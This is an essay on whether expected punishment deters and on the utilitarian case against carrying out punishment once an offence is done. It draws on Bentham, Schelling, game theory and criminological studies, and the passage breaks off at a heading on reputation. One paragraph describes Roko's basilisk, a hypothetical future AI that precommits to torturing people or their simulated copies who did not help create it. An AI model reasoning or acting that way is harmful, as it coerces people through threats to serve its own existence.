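# Whether Knowing of a Future Punishment Can Change Present Behaviour, and the Utilitarian Case Against Carrying It Out

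## The question and a worked example

People threaten punishment to change what someone else will do. Parents do it to children, and states do it to would-be thieves and to one another. Much of the theory of how such threats work comes from writers on criminal law. Cesare Beccaria in the 1760s and Jeremy Bentham in 1789 asked how severe the punishment for each crime should be if the aim is the greatest happiness of everyone, criminals included. In *Deterrent Punishment in Utilitarianism*, Sverdlik (2022) reconstructs their answer in simple arithmetic. Economists came to the subject later, through bargaining and the Cold War. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked how anyone can make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the threatener too. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) credits the book with showing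 game theorists the importance of people's ability to bind themselves to their threats and promises.

All of this work concerns two questions: whether a punishment that has not happened can change what someone does now, and whether any reason remains to inflict it once that person has acted. Fear of prison can clearly keep someone from stealing. But locking up a thief does not undo the theft, so it is much less clear why anyone who cares only about what happens from then on should do it. Worse, a thief who could work this out beforehand would have no reason to be afraid.

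### Three moments

When people talk about "the threat of punishment", they ordinarily don't distinguish between three things that happen at different times. The target is the person whose conduct the threat is meant to change, and the punisher is the agent who would inflict the punishment.

1. The target forms a belief about what the punisher will do. The belief may come from an announcement, from watching what happened to other people, or just from thinking about what sort of agent the punisher is.
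2. The target chooses whether to offend.
3. If the target has offended, the punisher inflicts the punishment or lets it go. Inflicting it is called follow-through.

The target's choice depends on what they already believe about the punishment, not on whether it is later carried out. An empty threat works on a target who expects the punisher to follow through, while even a punishment that is certain to come has no effect on a target who has never heard of it. Bentham called the punishment people expect "apparent" and the punishment actually inflicted "real". A future punishment can therefore affect present conduct without backward causation, provided that the target has some idea of it in advance. The connection between the belief and the follow-through remains puzzling, because a target who thinks carefully will ask what the punisher would have reason to do when the time came.

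### The payoffs

This example uses invented numbers, in units of welfare. The target gains 10 from an offence and other people lose 100, so the world is worse off by 90. If the punisher then punishes the target, the target loses 40 and the punisher loses 5 in trouble and expense, a further loss of 45.

| Course of events | Target | Other people | Punisher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
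| Offence, no punishment | 10 | −100 | 0 | −90 |
| Offence, then punishment | −30 | −100 | −5 | −135 |

The total for the last row counts the offender's suffering as a loss. A utilitarian can't leave it out, or count it as a gain on the grounds that the offender deserves it, though many people will want to. As Sverdlik puts the view, a criminal's pain is as great a loss to society, unit for unit, as an innocent person's, and it needs a benefit elsewhere to justify it.

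Adding up the rows also requires that one person's gains and losses be comparable with another's. If a person's utility only measures that person's own preferences, there is no obvious way to weigh the target's 10 against the 100 that other people lose. Utilitarians need some way to make this comparison, and we assume in this example that they have one.

The example leaves out most of what punishment does in practice. In one of Sverdlik's cases, each crime does 80 units of harm to its victim, and offenders are seldom caught. Punishing one convicted offender at a level of 160, with 40 more in administrative costs, prevents eight further crimes, so the net gain is 640 minus 200, or 440. A milder punishment of 80 yields a net gain of only 220. A harsher one of 240 prevents nine crimes but yields slightly less, 430, because the extra pain and expense outweigh the one extra crime prevented. The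 best level of severity is therefore not always the one that prevents the most crime.

Punishment does more good than harm in Sverdlik's case because it can prevent future crimes. The example in the table has no future crimes to prevent, because nobody else is watching and the target will not get another chance to offend. The threat was only ever meant to stop the one offence. Most real punishment is different, but the example is deliberately built this way to isolate the hard part of the problem.

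### What the target weighs

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent does the act. In the entry's umbrella example, the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 = 4. A rational walker therefore takes the umbrella, even though the best possible outcome is a dry day without it.

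The target faces the same kind of sum. Let $p$ be the probability, in the target's own estimation, that the punisher will follow through. Refraining is worth 0. Offending is worth

$$(1-p)\times 10 + p\times(10-40) = 10 - 40p.$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is greater than one quarter. A target who puts the chance of punishment at one in ten expects to gain 6 by offending and will offend, while one who puts it at one in two expects to lose 10 and won't. Here $p$ is the target's own estimate, which may be wrong. The true chance of punishment affects the decision only through that estimate.

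The 100 that other people lose does not enter the sum either, because the example assumes that the target is self-interested. Expected utility theory does not require selfishness. A target with some sympathy for the victims would value offending less, so a smaller threat would deter them. The assumption of self-interest also means that "utility" has two uses here that are easy to confuse. The target maximises their own expected utility, while a utilitarian cares about the total for everybody.

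On Sverdlik's definition, deterrence happens when people considering a crime choose not to commit it because they believe the possibility of punishment makes it too risky. This is narrower than "punishment reduces crime". A prisoner who cannot burgle houses because he is locked up is incapacitated, not deterred. Someone who leaves other people's laptops alone because they think stealing is wrong isn't deterred either. In the running example, a threat deters the target if the target would otherwise have offended and holds back because $p$ is above one quarter.

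### What makes a threat credible

A credible threat is one that the target has good reason to expect the punisher to carry out. A threat can deter without being credible, because a gullible target may believe a bluff. Most of the interesting cases involve a target who is not gullible.

The difficulty follows from the definition of a threat. Schelling uses the word for a declaration that one will do something if a certain event occurs, even though one would plainly prefer not to do it when the time came. If the speaker would be glad to act, he suggests calling it a warning. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because she would want to call them anyway. If she says that she will shoot him, which she would prefer not to do, she is making a threat. Schelling's most extreme example is a person who promises to blow up everyone in the room, himself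 included, unless somebody closes the window. Nobody will believe him unless he has left himself no choice.

By this standard, the punisher in the example is making a threat whether they are selfish or utilitarian. A selfish punisher would lose 5 by following through and gain nothing. A utilitarian punisher also counts the target's suffering, so for them the total would fall by 45.

Threatening a larger punishment gives the target reason to refrain at a lower probability of punishment, but it can also make the threat harder to believe. If the punishment harmed the target by 400 units instead of 40, the target would have reason to refrain at any probability above one in forty. Schelling holds that a threat is too large only when its size makes it less credible, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. On his view, threatening atomic destruction for small misdemeanours would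 be merely superfluous, unless the people threatened found it too awful to be real and ignored it. The problem is worse for a utilitarian punisher, because each unit of suffering added to the punishment gives the punisher that much more reason not to carry it out.

### Judging an act and judging a policy

Utilitarians hold that what matters morally is the total welfare of everyone affected, with each person's welfare counting equally. They disagree about what to apply this standard to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*, act-utilitarians apply it case by case. They consider the right act in any situation to be the one that produces more welfare than the available alternatives. Rule-utilitarians apply the standard to rules. They consider a rule justified if including it in our moral code would produce more welfare than including some other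 rule or none, and an act right if it conforms to a justified rule.

Suppose the target has already offended. An act-utilitarian punisher compares the two outcomes still possible, −90 without punishment and −135 with it, and lets the target go. Both totals include the damage from the offence, so that damage does not affect the choice.

A rule-utilitarian compares rules. If everyone knows the rule is never to punish, the target offends and the total is −90. If everyone knows the rule is to punish offenders, and the target believes it and holds back, the total is 0. Punishing can be the better rule even if it sometimes fails to deter. Let $q$ be the proportion of targets who offend despite the rule, assuming all of them would offend without it. The average total under the rule of punishing is then $-135q$, which is better than −90 as long as $q$ is below two thirds. So the rule-utilitarian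 favours punishing offenders, and when somebody offends, considers the punishment right because the rule requires it, although it makes things worse by 45 on that occasion.

The same contrast arises for people who are not utilitarians. A policy is a settled way of responding to each situation that might come up. One can judge the policy as a whole, by all the consequences of having it, including what other people do because they expect it, or one can judge each act separately when the time comes. John Rawls drew a closely related distinction in his essay "Two Concepts of Rules". Allan (2020), in *John Rawls*, describes it as the distinction between justifying a practice and justifying a particular action that falls under it. Punishment was one of Rawls's examples. Sverdlik points out that in legal systems different people do the two jobs, since legislators issue the threats and judges order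 officials to carry them out. The running example has only one punisher, who would like to have the policy before the target chooses and be rid of it afterwards.

The arithmetic is consistent because it involves two different comparisons. The first is between a policy of punishing offenders and a policy of never punishing them, and punishing can come out better by preventing the offence. The second is between punishing this offender and letting them go, once the offence has already happened. The policy can deter the target only if the target can tell that the punisher has it, so a secret policy prevents nothing and produces a loss of 45 every time it applies. Philosophers disagree about which comparison should decide what the punisher does once the threat has failed.

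One complication is that hardly any act-utilitarians recommend working out the consequences afresh on every occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) separates a criterion of wrongness, which settles whether an act was wrong, from a decision procedure, which is how people should choose. Most philosophers who accept the act-based criterion still advise following good general rules. People often lack the information for the calculation, or getting it would take more effort than the decision is worth, and they make mistakes, especially in their own favour. They would also find it hard to trust one another if everyone were known to calculate each time. An act-utilitarian judge might therefore have good reasons to sentence by rule. But the punisher in the example knows all the numbers and adds them up correctly without effort. Only the last reason, about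 what other people expect, still applies, and by the time of the follow-through the target's expectations have already had any effect they were going to have.

### A punisher that does not yet exist

This problem became widely known through an argument that a user called Roko posted in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about decision theory and artificial intelligence. He suggested that a future superintelligent machine, built to promote human values, might have committed itself in advance to punishing people who had known about threats to humanity's survival and had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would push people to give more now, making the machine more likely to come into being. Because the machine might arrive long after those people had made their choices, or had died, many versions of the story have it punish copies of them.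 *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes a threat to clone a person and torture the clone, while in other versions the copies are computer simulations. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing it was supposed to put the hearer in danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which drew far more attention to it, according to LessWrong's article on the episode. The target forms a belief and makes a choice today, before the punisher exists. The punisher has sent no message and would follow through, if at all, long after the choice.

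## How expecting a punishment changes what people do

In the umbrella example, the walker sees clouds in the morning, expects rain later and takes an umbrella. The walker would have done the same if the afternoon had stayed dry. Threats of punishment work in the same way. Something in the present, such as a law, a warning, a rumour or the punisher's known temper, leads the target to expect a punishment, and the target acts on that expectation. The punishment itself plays no part in the choice, so an empty threat can deter someone, but a punishment they don't know about can't.

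Expectations of punishment and actual punishments tend to go together because they often have a common source. In the same way, the clouds that make a walker expect rain also produce the rain. A judge's sternness gives people reason to expect prison and is also why she sends them there. Whether the punisher would follow through therefore matters to deterrence only to the extent that the target can see some sign of it beforehand.

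### The condition for deterrence

With a gain of 10 and a punishment of 40, the threat in the running example works once $p$, the target's own estimate of the chance of punishment, rises above one quarter. More generally, let $G$ be the gain that the target expects from the offence and $S$ the loss from the punishment. If refraining is worth 0, the threat deters when

$$pS > G.$$

All three quantities are what the target believes them to be. Bentham added another factor, proximity, which is how soon the pleasure or pain will come. Sverdlik represents it as a fraction that reduces the weight people give to future pleasures and pains. Call this fraction $d$. If the gain comes at once and the punishment later, the condition becomes $pdS > G$. Suppose the gain is 10 and the punishment, a year away, is 40. If the target gives next year's pain half the weight of today's, the punishment feels like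 20, and the threat works only if $p$ is above one half. If the target gives it a fifth of the weight, the punishment feels like 8, and even a certain punishment won't deter. Some philosophers think it irrational to care less about a pain merely because it is further off. As Sverdlik points out, this doesn't matter for a theory of what deters people, so long as people actually think this way.

Delay can also make a punishment worse, because the wait can become part of it. In a chapter called *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin notes that it is always better to put off a fine, but that someone facing another kind of punishment may rationally want to get it over with.

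Doubt lowers $p$, which is usually the probability that several things all happen. Suppose the target thinks there is a 0.5 chance that anyone will find out who did it, a 0.8 chance that the punisher will then be able to punish, and a 0.5 chance that the punisher will still want to. Multiplying these gives 0.2, which is too low to deter the target, though none of the three doubts seems enough to prevent deterrence alone. A target who maximises expected utility considers only the average probability of punishment. If the target can't tell whether the punisher always follows through or never does, and thinks the two equally likely, $p$ is one half (given certain detection) and the target will hold back.

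People also differ in what they stand to gain, so no single punishment deters everybody. Sverdlik mentions a debtor who will go bankrupt unless he steals from his employer, and a homeless person who would rather spend the winter in jail than on the street. In such cases, the remedy may be to make obeying the law more attractive, for example by offering job training. In the running example, if refraining were worth 6 to the target instead of 0, the threat would work at any probability of punishment above one tenth.

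### Bentham's profit and loss

The distinction between apparent and real punishment comes from a short chapter on the "expense" of punishment in Bentham's *The Rationale of Punishment*. Bentham treats punishment as an investment in which pain is the capital the legislator risks and the prevention of crime is the return. He concedes that this vocabulary may seem pedantic, but he prefers it because calling a punishment "mild" or "rigorous" already suggests a judgment about it. He calls a punishment economical if it achieves its effect with the least possible suffering, and too expensive if it does more harm than good or if a smaller punishment would have worked as well.

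The real value of a punishment is what a cool and fully informed observer would take it to be, and offenders learn it by going through the punishment. The apparent value is how the punishment looks beforehand to an offender or to someone tempted to become one. Since only the apparent value influences conduct, it produces all of the benefit, while the real value is the harm done to get that benefit. Bentham would inflict real punishment only to produce the appearance, to reform the offender or to compensate the victim. He would never hang a man if hanging an effigy frightened people just as much.

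He tests this by imagining a state that punishes every offender in secret. The punishments do as much harm as ever but almost no good, because the offenders don't expect them and nobody else learns of them. He does not think this far-fetched, since a court applying unwritten law to a new kind of case imposes a punishment nobody had announced, and even when a statute is written down, the people it was meant for may never learn of it.

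A punishment can reach people's minds through the law's description of it or through the sight of its being carried out in public. Bentham wants the description to list everything the punishment involves, because a part that people don't know about cannot motivate them. Three maxims follow. Other things being equal, a punishment is better if it is

1. easier to learn about,
2. easier to remember, and
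3. greater in appearance compared with what it really is.

The third maxim seems to conflict with his demand for an exact description. The two could be reconciled if the legislator must leave nothing out but may choose punishments that look worse than they are. Suppose a punishment takes 15 units of welfare from the target but looks from outside as if it would take 40. It deters a first-time offender as well as the punishment in the running example does, and carrying it out destroys 20 units (including the punisher's 5) instead of 45. But the advantage shrinks as the punishment is used. Sverdlik observes that experienced criminals revise their estimates of how bad and how likely punishment is, and they may tell their friends.

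In this chapter Bentham also doesn't count the fear of punishment as a harm. Believing in a punishment can make people unhappy even if it never comes. *The Emotional Toll of Hell* presents evidence from cross-country comparisons and experiments that believing in hell lowers people's well-being. A utilitarian would have to count some of the apparent punishment as a harm as well.

### Certainty and severity

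In the formula $pS > G$, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity, but research on crime mostly finds that the effects differ. Nagin (2013), in an earlier review also called *Deterrence*, reported that studies of changes in police presence consistently find that more police, or better-placed police, deter crime. Studies of lengthening already long prison sentences found a modest effect at most, and he judged that studies of capital punishment provided no useful information on whether it deters. The National Institute of Justice drew on another of his essays in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which told lawmakers that even draconian punishments do little to deter criminals who see only a slim chance of getting caught. A review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

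At least two explanations of these findings are consistent with the formula. Nagin's later chapter points to informal penalties such as censure. If getting caught brings disgrace whatever the sentence, then a higher chance of capture raises both the expected disgrace and the expected prison term, while a longer sentence raises only the expected prison term. Discounting would have a similar effect. Suppose someone gives each successive year in prison 80 per cent of the weight of the year before. Ten years then count as about 4.5 years at full weight, and twenty years as about 4.9. Doubling the sentence would therefore increase the expected loss by only about 11 per cent, while doubling the chance of receiving it would double the expected loss.

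Experiments let researchers set the probability and severity of punishment. In *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment* (2025), participants who received mild but frequent punishments avoided the punished action more than participants who received severe but rare ones. The difference was reliable but accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in behaviour. More frequent punishment also made participants more likely to be classed as "Sensitive" and less likely to be classed as "Compulsive", and once the researchers took these types into account, frequency had no significant further effect. Because participants were learning from punishments they had already felt, the experiment is less informative about how people respond to punishments they have only heard of.

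A more recent experiment comes closer to a pure threat, and in it the severity of the punishment accounted for most of the deterrent effect. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points, worth about nine euros, that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another member chose the chance of detecting this, between 25 and 85 per cent, with higher chances costing more. A taker who was detected lost the 1,500 points again and paid a fine of 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. Takers knew the size of the fine but had to guess the chance of detection.

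Because detection wipes out the gain here as well as bringing a fine $s$, the threshold is slightly different from the one in the running example. A selfish taker who weighs gains and losses equally should hold back if

$$p > \frac{1500}{1500+s}.$$

That is 94 per cent for the smallest fine, which is higher than any chance of detection in the study, and 68, 54 and 44 per cent for the others. People took much less often when the fine was at least 700 than when it was 100. Expecting a high chance of detection had a weaker effect, which was only marginally significant even after adjusting for differences between participants.

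This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in studies of crime, most likely because people in the experiment could see the size of the fine. The largest fine was also nineteen times the smallest. A would-be burglar can see a police car but probably doesn't know that the legislature has raised the maximum sentence from ten years to twelve. The studies of crime therefore don't show that people are indifferent to how severe a punishment is.

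### Do beliefs follow the facts?

If punishment works through belief, a government that punishes more gets more deterrence only if people notice. Kleck, Sever and colleagues tested whether they do in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2005). They telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States and asked how certain, severe and swift punishment was in their county for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary. They then compared the answers with the counties' actual punishment of these crimes from 1988 to 1998. Five measures of punishment for each of the four crimes gave 20 estimates of whether people in more punitive counties thought punishment was more certain, severe or swift. Two estimates were positive and statistically significant, one was negative and significant, and 17 could not be told apart from zero. At the usual 5 per cent standard,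 chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20.

Criminals and non-criminals in the survey did not differ significantly in how they perceived the risks, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Gary Kleck*, a profile of the lead author's work. The result therefore can't be explained simply by law-abiding people having no reason to know the risks. *Arrested Development* lists several later studies, none of which found any relation between the actual risk of punishment and people's beliefs about it. It also quotes Nagin's 1998 warning that even if people's beliefs about punishment affect whether they commit crimes, policy can't deter crime unless it can change those beliefs.

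Criminologists disagree about how much it matters that people's estimates of the risk of punishment don't match official statistics. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* describes one camp that treats the mismatch as a challenge to deterrence theory, and another that considers it misleading and uninformative. The paper re-examines estimates from 1,500 people in 54 urban counties using an idea from behavioural economics called coherent arbitrariness. People asked for a number may pick one almost at random and still be consistent afterwards, for instance by always rating robbery as riskier than burglary. If so, comparing their numbers with official statistics is a poor test of whether they respond to risk.

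*Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks* explains what it would mean for deterrence research if the sceptics are right. More than 80 per cent of the deterrence research in economics journals compares whole areas to see whether places that punish more have less crime. If people there don't know that their area punishes more, the comparison is weak evidence about deterrence. Any difference in crime would need another explanation, such as more burglars being in prison.

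Kleck and colleagues tested whether differences in punishment between counties show up in people's beliefs, not whether those beliefs affect conduct. If people everywhere think that robbers risk prison, the threat could be deterring robbery in all 54 counties even though the differences between them go unnoticed. The result gives legislators reason to doubt that adding to existing punishments would deter more crime, but it doesn't show that abolishing punishment would make no difference.

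It is also compatible with the evidence on policing. Apel's research review, *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concludes that people have a general but imperfect knowledge of legal penalties, but are still sensitive to changes in enforcement, especially for offences that concern them personally. The National Academies add that people's estimates of the chance of arrest depend heavily on the situation and on their own past, including whether the police have ever caught them. People are more likely to notice an officer on the corner than to know the county's conviction rate. Earlier studies found that people sensibly raise their estimates after an arrest, but this effect may fade. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) examines a pattern that psychologists have found elsewhere, in which people change their beliefs as soon as they get new information and then drift back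 towards what they thought before.

### Belief in hell

Hell is a useful case because nobody has seen anyone sent there, so any effect the belief has on behaviour doesn't depend on seeing the punishment carried out. Apart from the delay, the threat also fits the deterrence condition well, because the punisher sees everything, catches everyone and can make the punishment as severe as he likes.

Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, combined surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries, taken between 1981 and 2007, with United Nations figures on ten kinds of crime. Crime was lower in countries where more people believed in hell and higher in countries where more people believed in heaven. Holding belief in heaven fixed, one standard deviation more belief in hell went with 1.94 standard deviations less crime, or 1.70 after controlling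 for income, inequality, imprisonment, dominant religion and other differences. With these controls, belief in hell predicted lower rates of only four of the ten crimes (assault, rape, theft and drug offences) at the paper's recommended significance level. It predicted more kidnapping, at a weaker level of significance.

Coefficients this large are a reason for caution. They tend to appear in a regression when two predictors rise and fall together, as belief in heaven and belief in hell do. Each coefficient describes a change of one standard deviation in one belief while the other stays fixed, which seldom happens in real countries. The data mostly show that crime is higher where belief in heaven is much more common than belief in hell, and the study's own graph plots crime against that gap. As a reader pointed out under Gelman's *Belief in hell is associated with lower crime rates* (2012),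 a blog post about the study, the gap is zero both for someone who believes in heaven and hell and for someone who believes in neither, so a country full of people terrified of hell and a country full of atheists can appear at the same point on the graph.

Gelman, a statistician, also questioned the crime figures. Two of the points, apparently Sweden and Norway, had higher crime rates than the United States, which he thought could not be right, but he could not check because the processed data had not been released. Another reader looked up the official statistics and found that differing definitions probably explained part of the gap, since the American figures covered only aggravated assaults and the Swedish ones almost certainly covered all assaults. But Sweden's higher theft rates seemed to be real. Homicide rates are easier to compare, and an earlier study, *Religious cosmologies and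 homicide rates among nations* (Jensen, 2006), had found that some aspects of religiosity went with more homicide and others with less.

A more general problem is that countries are not independent pieces of evidence. Neighbours and former colonies share religion, institutions and much else, so sixty-seven countries may amount to far fewer separate cases. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data in which two variables had no causal connection but each was strongly clustered in space. Ordinary regressions found a relationship up to 77 per cent of the time, against an expected rate of about 5 per cent. When the team reanalysed twelve published correlations between countries, six became compatible with no association. The hell study was not among the twelve, so its result may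 hold. Shariff and Rhemtulla checked that their pattern held within three of four continental zones, but Claessens and colleagues argue that splitting the world into regions is not enough, because countries within a region still resemble one another.

Shariff and Rhemtulla acknowledge that correlations can't establish causation, and they rely on laboratory studies to make a causal explanation plausible. In one, Christian participants spent ten minutes writing about a forgiving God, a punishing God, a forgiving or punishing human, or something neutral, and then could overpay themselves for solving anagrams. Those who had written about a forgiving God took nearly two dollars too much, and the others less than 50 cents. Writing about a punishing God made no difference compared with the neutral topic, because people in both groups took so little that there was hardly any theft to prevent. The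 experiment therefore supports the claim that expecting forgiveness makes people less restrained, but it leaves open whether expecting punishment makes them more restrained. They also suggest that whole societies could be affected, if countries that believe in a forgiving God come to punish less severely on earth.

### Believing in a punishment nobody has seen

People who have seen a judge jail burglars can expect burglary to be punished without having to work out the judge's motives. If there has been no example, their belief has to come from what the punisher announces or from what they can work out about the punisher's motives.

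Announcements clearly can work. In focused deterrence programmes, police typically tell gang members in person what will happen if the shootings continue. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) combines 50 controlled evaluations and reports 23 per cent less crime in the treated groups, or 16 per cent less in the nine randomised trials. But these programmes combine threats with social services and community pressure, and Braga and his colleagues say further research is needed to tell which parts reduce crime. The gang members also know from experience that the police arrest people.

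An announcement with nothing behind it is weaker evidence, because bluffers make announcements too. Suppose the target starts out thinking there is a 0.2 chance that the punisher is the sort who follows through. Punishers of that sort always announce their threats, and bluffers do so with probability $b$. After hearing the threat, the target should believe in follow-through with probability

$$p = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8b}.$$

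If every bluffer makes the threat, $b$ is 1 and the target still puts the chance of punishment at 0.2. That is below the 0.25 needed to deter the target in the running example, so the target offends. If only half of bluffers make the threat, $p$ rises to one third and the threat deters the target. So an announcement persuades a careful target only to the extent that insincere punishers are less likely than sincere ones to make it.

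Friehe and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how well ordinary people reason about punishers' motives. When participants chose the fines deliberately, the enforcers chose higher chances of detection to go with higher fines, so a taker could have treated a large fine as a sign of strict monitoring. Friehe and colleagues asked takers what chance of detection they expected at each level of fine, and paid them for correct answers. On average the answers barely changed with the fine, but 34 per cent of takers expected stricter monitoring with higher fines and 33 per cent expected laxer monitoring. The rest expected no difference or showed no clear pattern. Both expectations are reasonable, because a large fine may show that the enforcers are serious, or it may be their way of saving money on monitoring.

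Someone who believes that God punishes sinners in hell because they deserve it doesn't face this difficulty in the same form, because the motive they attribute to God remains after the sin. The punisher in the running example, whether selfish or utilitarian, has no such motive and would rather let the offender go. If the target knows this and expects the punisher to decide on that basis when the time comes, then $p$ is close to zero and the target offends.

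## Why punishing gains nothing once the choice is made

Suppose the target in the running example has gone ahead. Sparing them leaves the total at −90, while punishing them lowers it to −135. No later act can undo the 90 already lost, so the seriousness of the offence makes no difference to the decision. If the offence had caused other people a loss of 10,000, the totals would be −9,990 and −10,035, and punishing would again make things worse by 45. For a utilitarian, a more serious crime strengthens the case for punishing only because it is more important to prevent the next crime of that kind, and the example has no next crime.

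### Reasoning backwards

The target can make this calculation too. Game theorists solve such problems by backward induction. They start with the last decision, work out what the person making it would do, and take that as given when analysing the decision before it. Here the punisher decides last and, whether selfish or utilitarian, would spare the target, so a target who foresees this will offend.

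The threat could work under a weaker standard, Nash equilibrium, in which each player has a complete plan of action and no player could do better by changing only their own plan. Two of the example's equilibria matter here. In one, the target offends and the punisher plans to spare offenders. In the other, the punisher plans to punish offenders and the target refrains. The punisher loses nothing by planning to punish as long as the target refrains. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) makes this point about a similar game. But the target refrains only because they expect a punishment that the punisher would not want to carry out if the target did offend.

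According to Econlib, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter standard, subgame perfection, in 1965 to eliminate unreasonable equilibria. A subgame is what remains of a game after some point, provided everyone knows what has happened so far. Plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. In the example, only the punisher's choice remains after the offence, and punishing is the worse option. Subgame perfection therefore rules out the equilibrium with a total of 0 and leaves only the one in which the target offends and goes free, with a total of −90.

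This result holds only if the target knows the punisher's payoffs and expects the punisher to act on them. The punisher must also consider only the future consequences of punishing, a restriction that some decision theories reject.

### Bentham's four tests

When deciding whether to punish, utilitarians ordinarily consider only what will happen afterwards, and the offence is not a consequence of punishing it. In *The Rationale of Punishment*, Bentham defined punishment as an evil that one person directly intends for another because of something that appears to have been done or left undone. Since he counted the offender's welfare like anybody else's, he held that only the prevention of some greater evil could justify a punishment. In *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he wrote that punishment fails this requirement when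 it is groundless, inefficacious, unprofitable or needless.

He meant these as tests for legislators deciding whether to attach a penalty to a kind of act. Before the target has chosen, the penalty in the running example passes all four. It may stop an offence that does a net harm of 90, and if it does, nobody has to suffer the penalty. Applying the tests to the single act of punishing, after the threat has failed, gives different results.

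Bentham calls a punishment groundless when there is no mischief for it to prevent, because the act it punishes does no harm on the whole. His examples include an act that the person affected freely consented to, and damage done as a precaution against an immediate calamity. The offence in the running example did a lot of harm, so punishing it is not groundless in Bentham's sense, but there is no mischief left for the punishment to prevent.

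Bentham calls a punishment inefficacious if it cannot prevent the mischief. His list covers people who could not have known of the penalty, including anyone punished under a law passed after the act. It also covers infants, the insane and the drunk, people who don't realise what they are doing, people who fear something worse than the penalty, and people whom someone else physically forces to move. The target understood the threat and ignored it, so they fit none of these categories. But punishing them has the same defect as passing a law after the act, because it comes too late to influence their choice.

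The punishment is most obviously unprofitable, since it does 45 units of harm and prevents none. The true figure may be higher. *The Rationale of Punishment* divides the harm of punishment into four branches:

1. the frustration of people who obey the law and go without what they wanted,
2. the fear felt by people who have broken it,
3. the suffering of the punishment itself, and
4. the distress of the sufferers' families and others connected with them.

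Bentham therefore counts fear as a harm, although he leaves it out when he contrasts real with apparent punishment. The figure of 45 includes only the target's suffering and the punisher's expense, so it is too low if the target has children or spends a month dreading the punishment.

A punishment is needless if something less harmful would work as well. Bentham's example is the spreading of harmful opinions, which he thought a government should answer with argument rather than punishment. In the running example, punishing the target prevents no future offences, so leaving the target alone works just as well and does less harm.

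Bentham accepted this conclusion. He thought that if an offence could never be repeated, by anyone, punishing it would only add a second evil to the first. But he thought that leaving a real crime unpunished encourages the offender, and everyone else with similar motives and opportunities, to commit others like it.

### What could restore a reason to punish

Bentham thought punishment was useful mainly because it controls what people do later. It can control offenders by changing their will or removing their power to offend, and everyone else by example. He considered example the most important, because the people who might be tempted to commit a crime usually far outnumber the person who committed it.

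Punishing reduces total welfare by 45 and each further offence reduces it by 90, so punishing is worthwhile if the punisher expects it to prevent more than half an offence. If a thousand people hear about the punishment and each becomes a tenth of a percentage point less likely to offend, it prevents one offence on average, for a net gain of 45. A utilitarian who is unsure whether anybody will find out should weight the deterrent effect by the probability that they will. The punishment's value as an example is zero only if the punisher is certain that nobody will ever know.

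Punishing may also be useful if the punisher and the target will deal with each other again. A target who has been punished once has good reason to expect it again, and may hold back next time. If they will never meet again, this benefit disappears too, except to the extent that the experience makes the target more wary of other punishers.

Incapacitation and reform are different because they don't depend on what anyone else believes. Suppose the punisher acts in complete secrecy and will never face another offender, but the target has a 60 per cent chance of committing a similar offence against strangers. Locking the target up would prevent an expected loss of 54, which is more than the loss of 45 it would cause. The running example excludes this only by stipulating that the target will have no second chance to offend. But a punisher who locks people up because they are dangerous would have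 the same reason to lock up an equally dangerous person who had done nothing yet. The danger may also not support the threatened punishment. If the threat was a whipping, the target's dangerousness is a reason to do something else.

Compensation is the strongest remaining reason to punish. Suppose the punishment is a payment that harms the target by 40 and benefits the victims by 40. The total is then −95, because the only net loss is the punisher's 5. If the victims are poorer than the target and the same money benefits them by 50, the total is −85, which is better than sparing the target. This holds even if nobody else sees the payment and it affects no later choices. But Bentham thought that paying a sum as compensation generally hurts more than losing the same sum as a punishment, because the payer regrets seeing an adversary profit. In any case, compensation is only a reason to transfer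 resources, and a utilitarian would be glad if the target didn't mind paying. It also does nothing for victims who are dead.

Victims may also enjoy seeing the offender suffer. Bentham was willing to count this pleasure when no extra punishment is needed to produce it, but he claimed that it can never be as great as the pain that produces it. *Cases Unmeet for Punishment* offers no evidence for this claim, and nothing in utilitarianism guarantees it. If a hundred victims each gained one unit of welfare from hearing of the punishment, their combined gain of 100 would be more than twice the total welfare lost through it. But a secret punishment can please only the punisher, and the punisher's loss of 5 in the example already takes any such pleasure into account.

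So a punisher who acts last, only once and unobserved may still have a reason to make the target pay compensation, or to restrain or reform a target who remains dangerous. If the target is harmless and the damage can't be repaired, such a punisher has no utilitarian reason to punish. Few real cases come close to this, though retaliation after an all-out nuclear attack might.

### Punishing for the sake of a reputation

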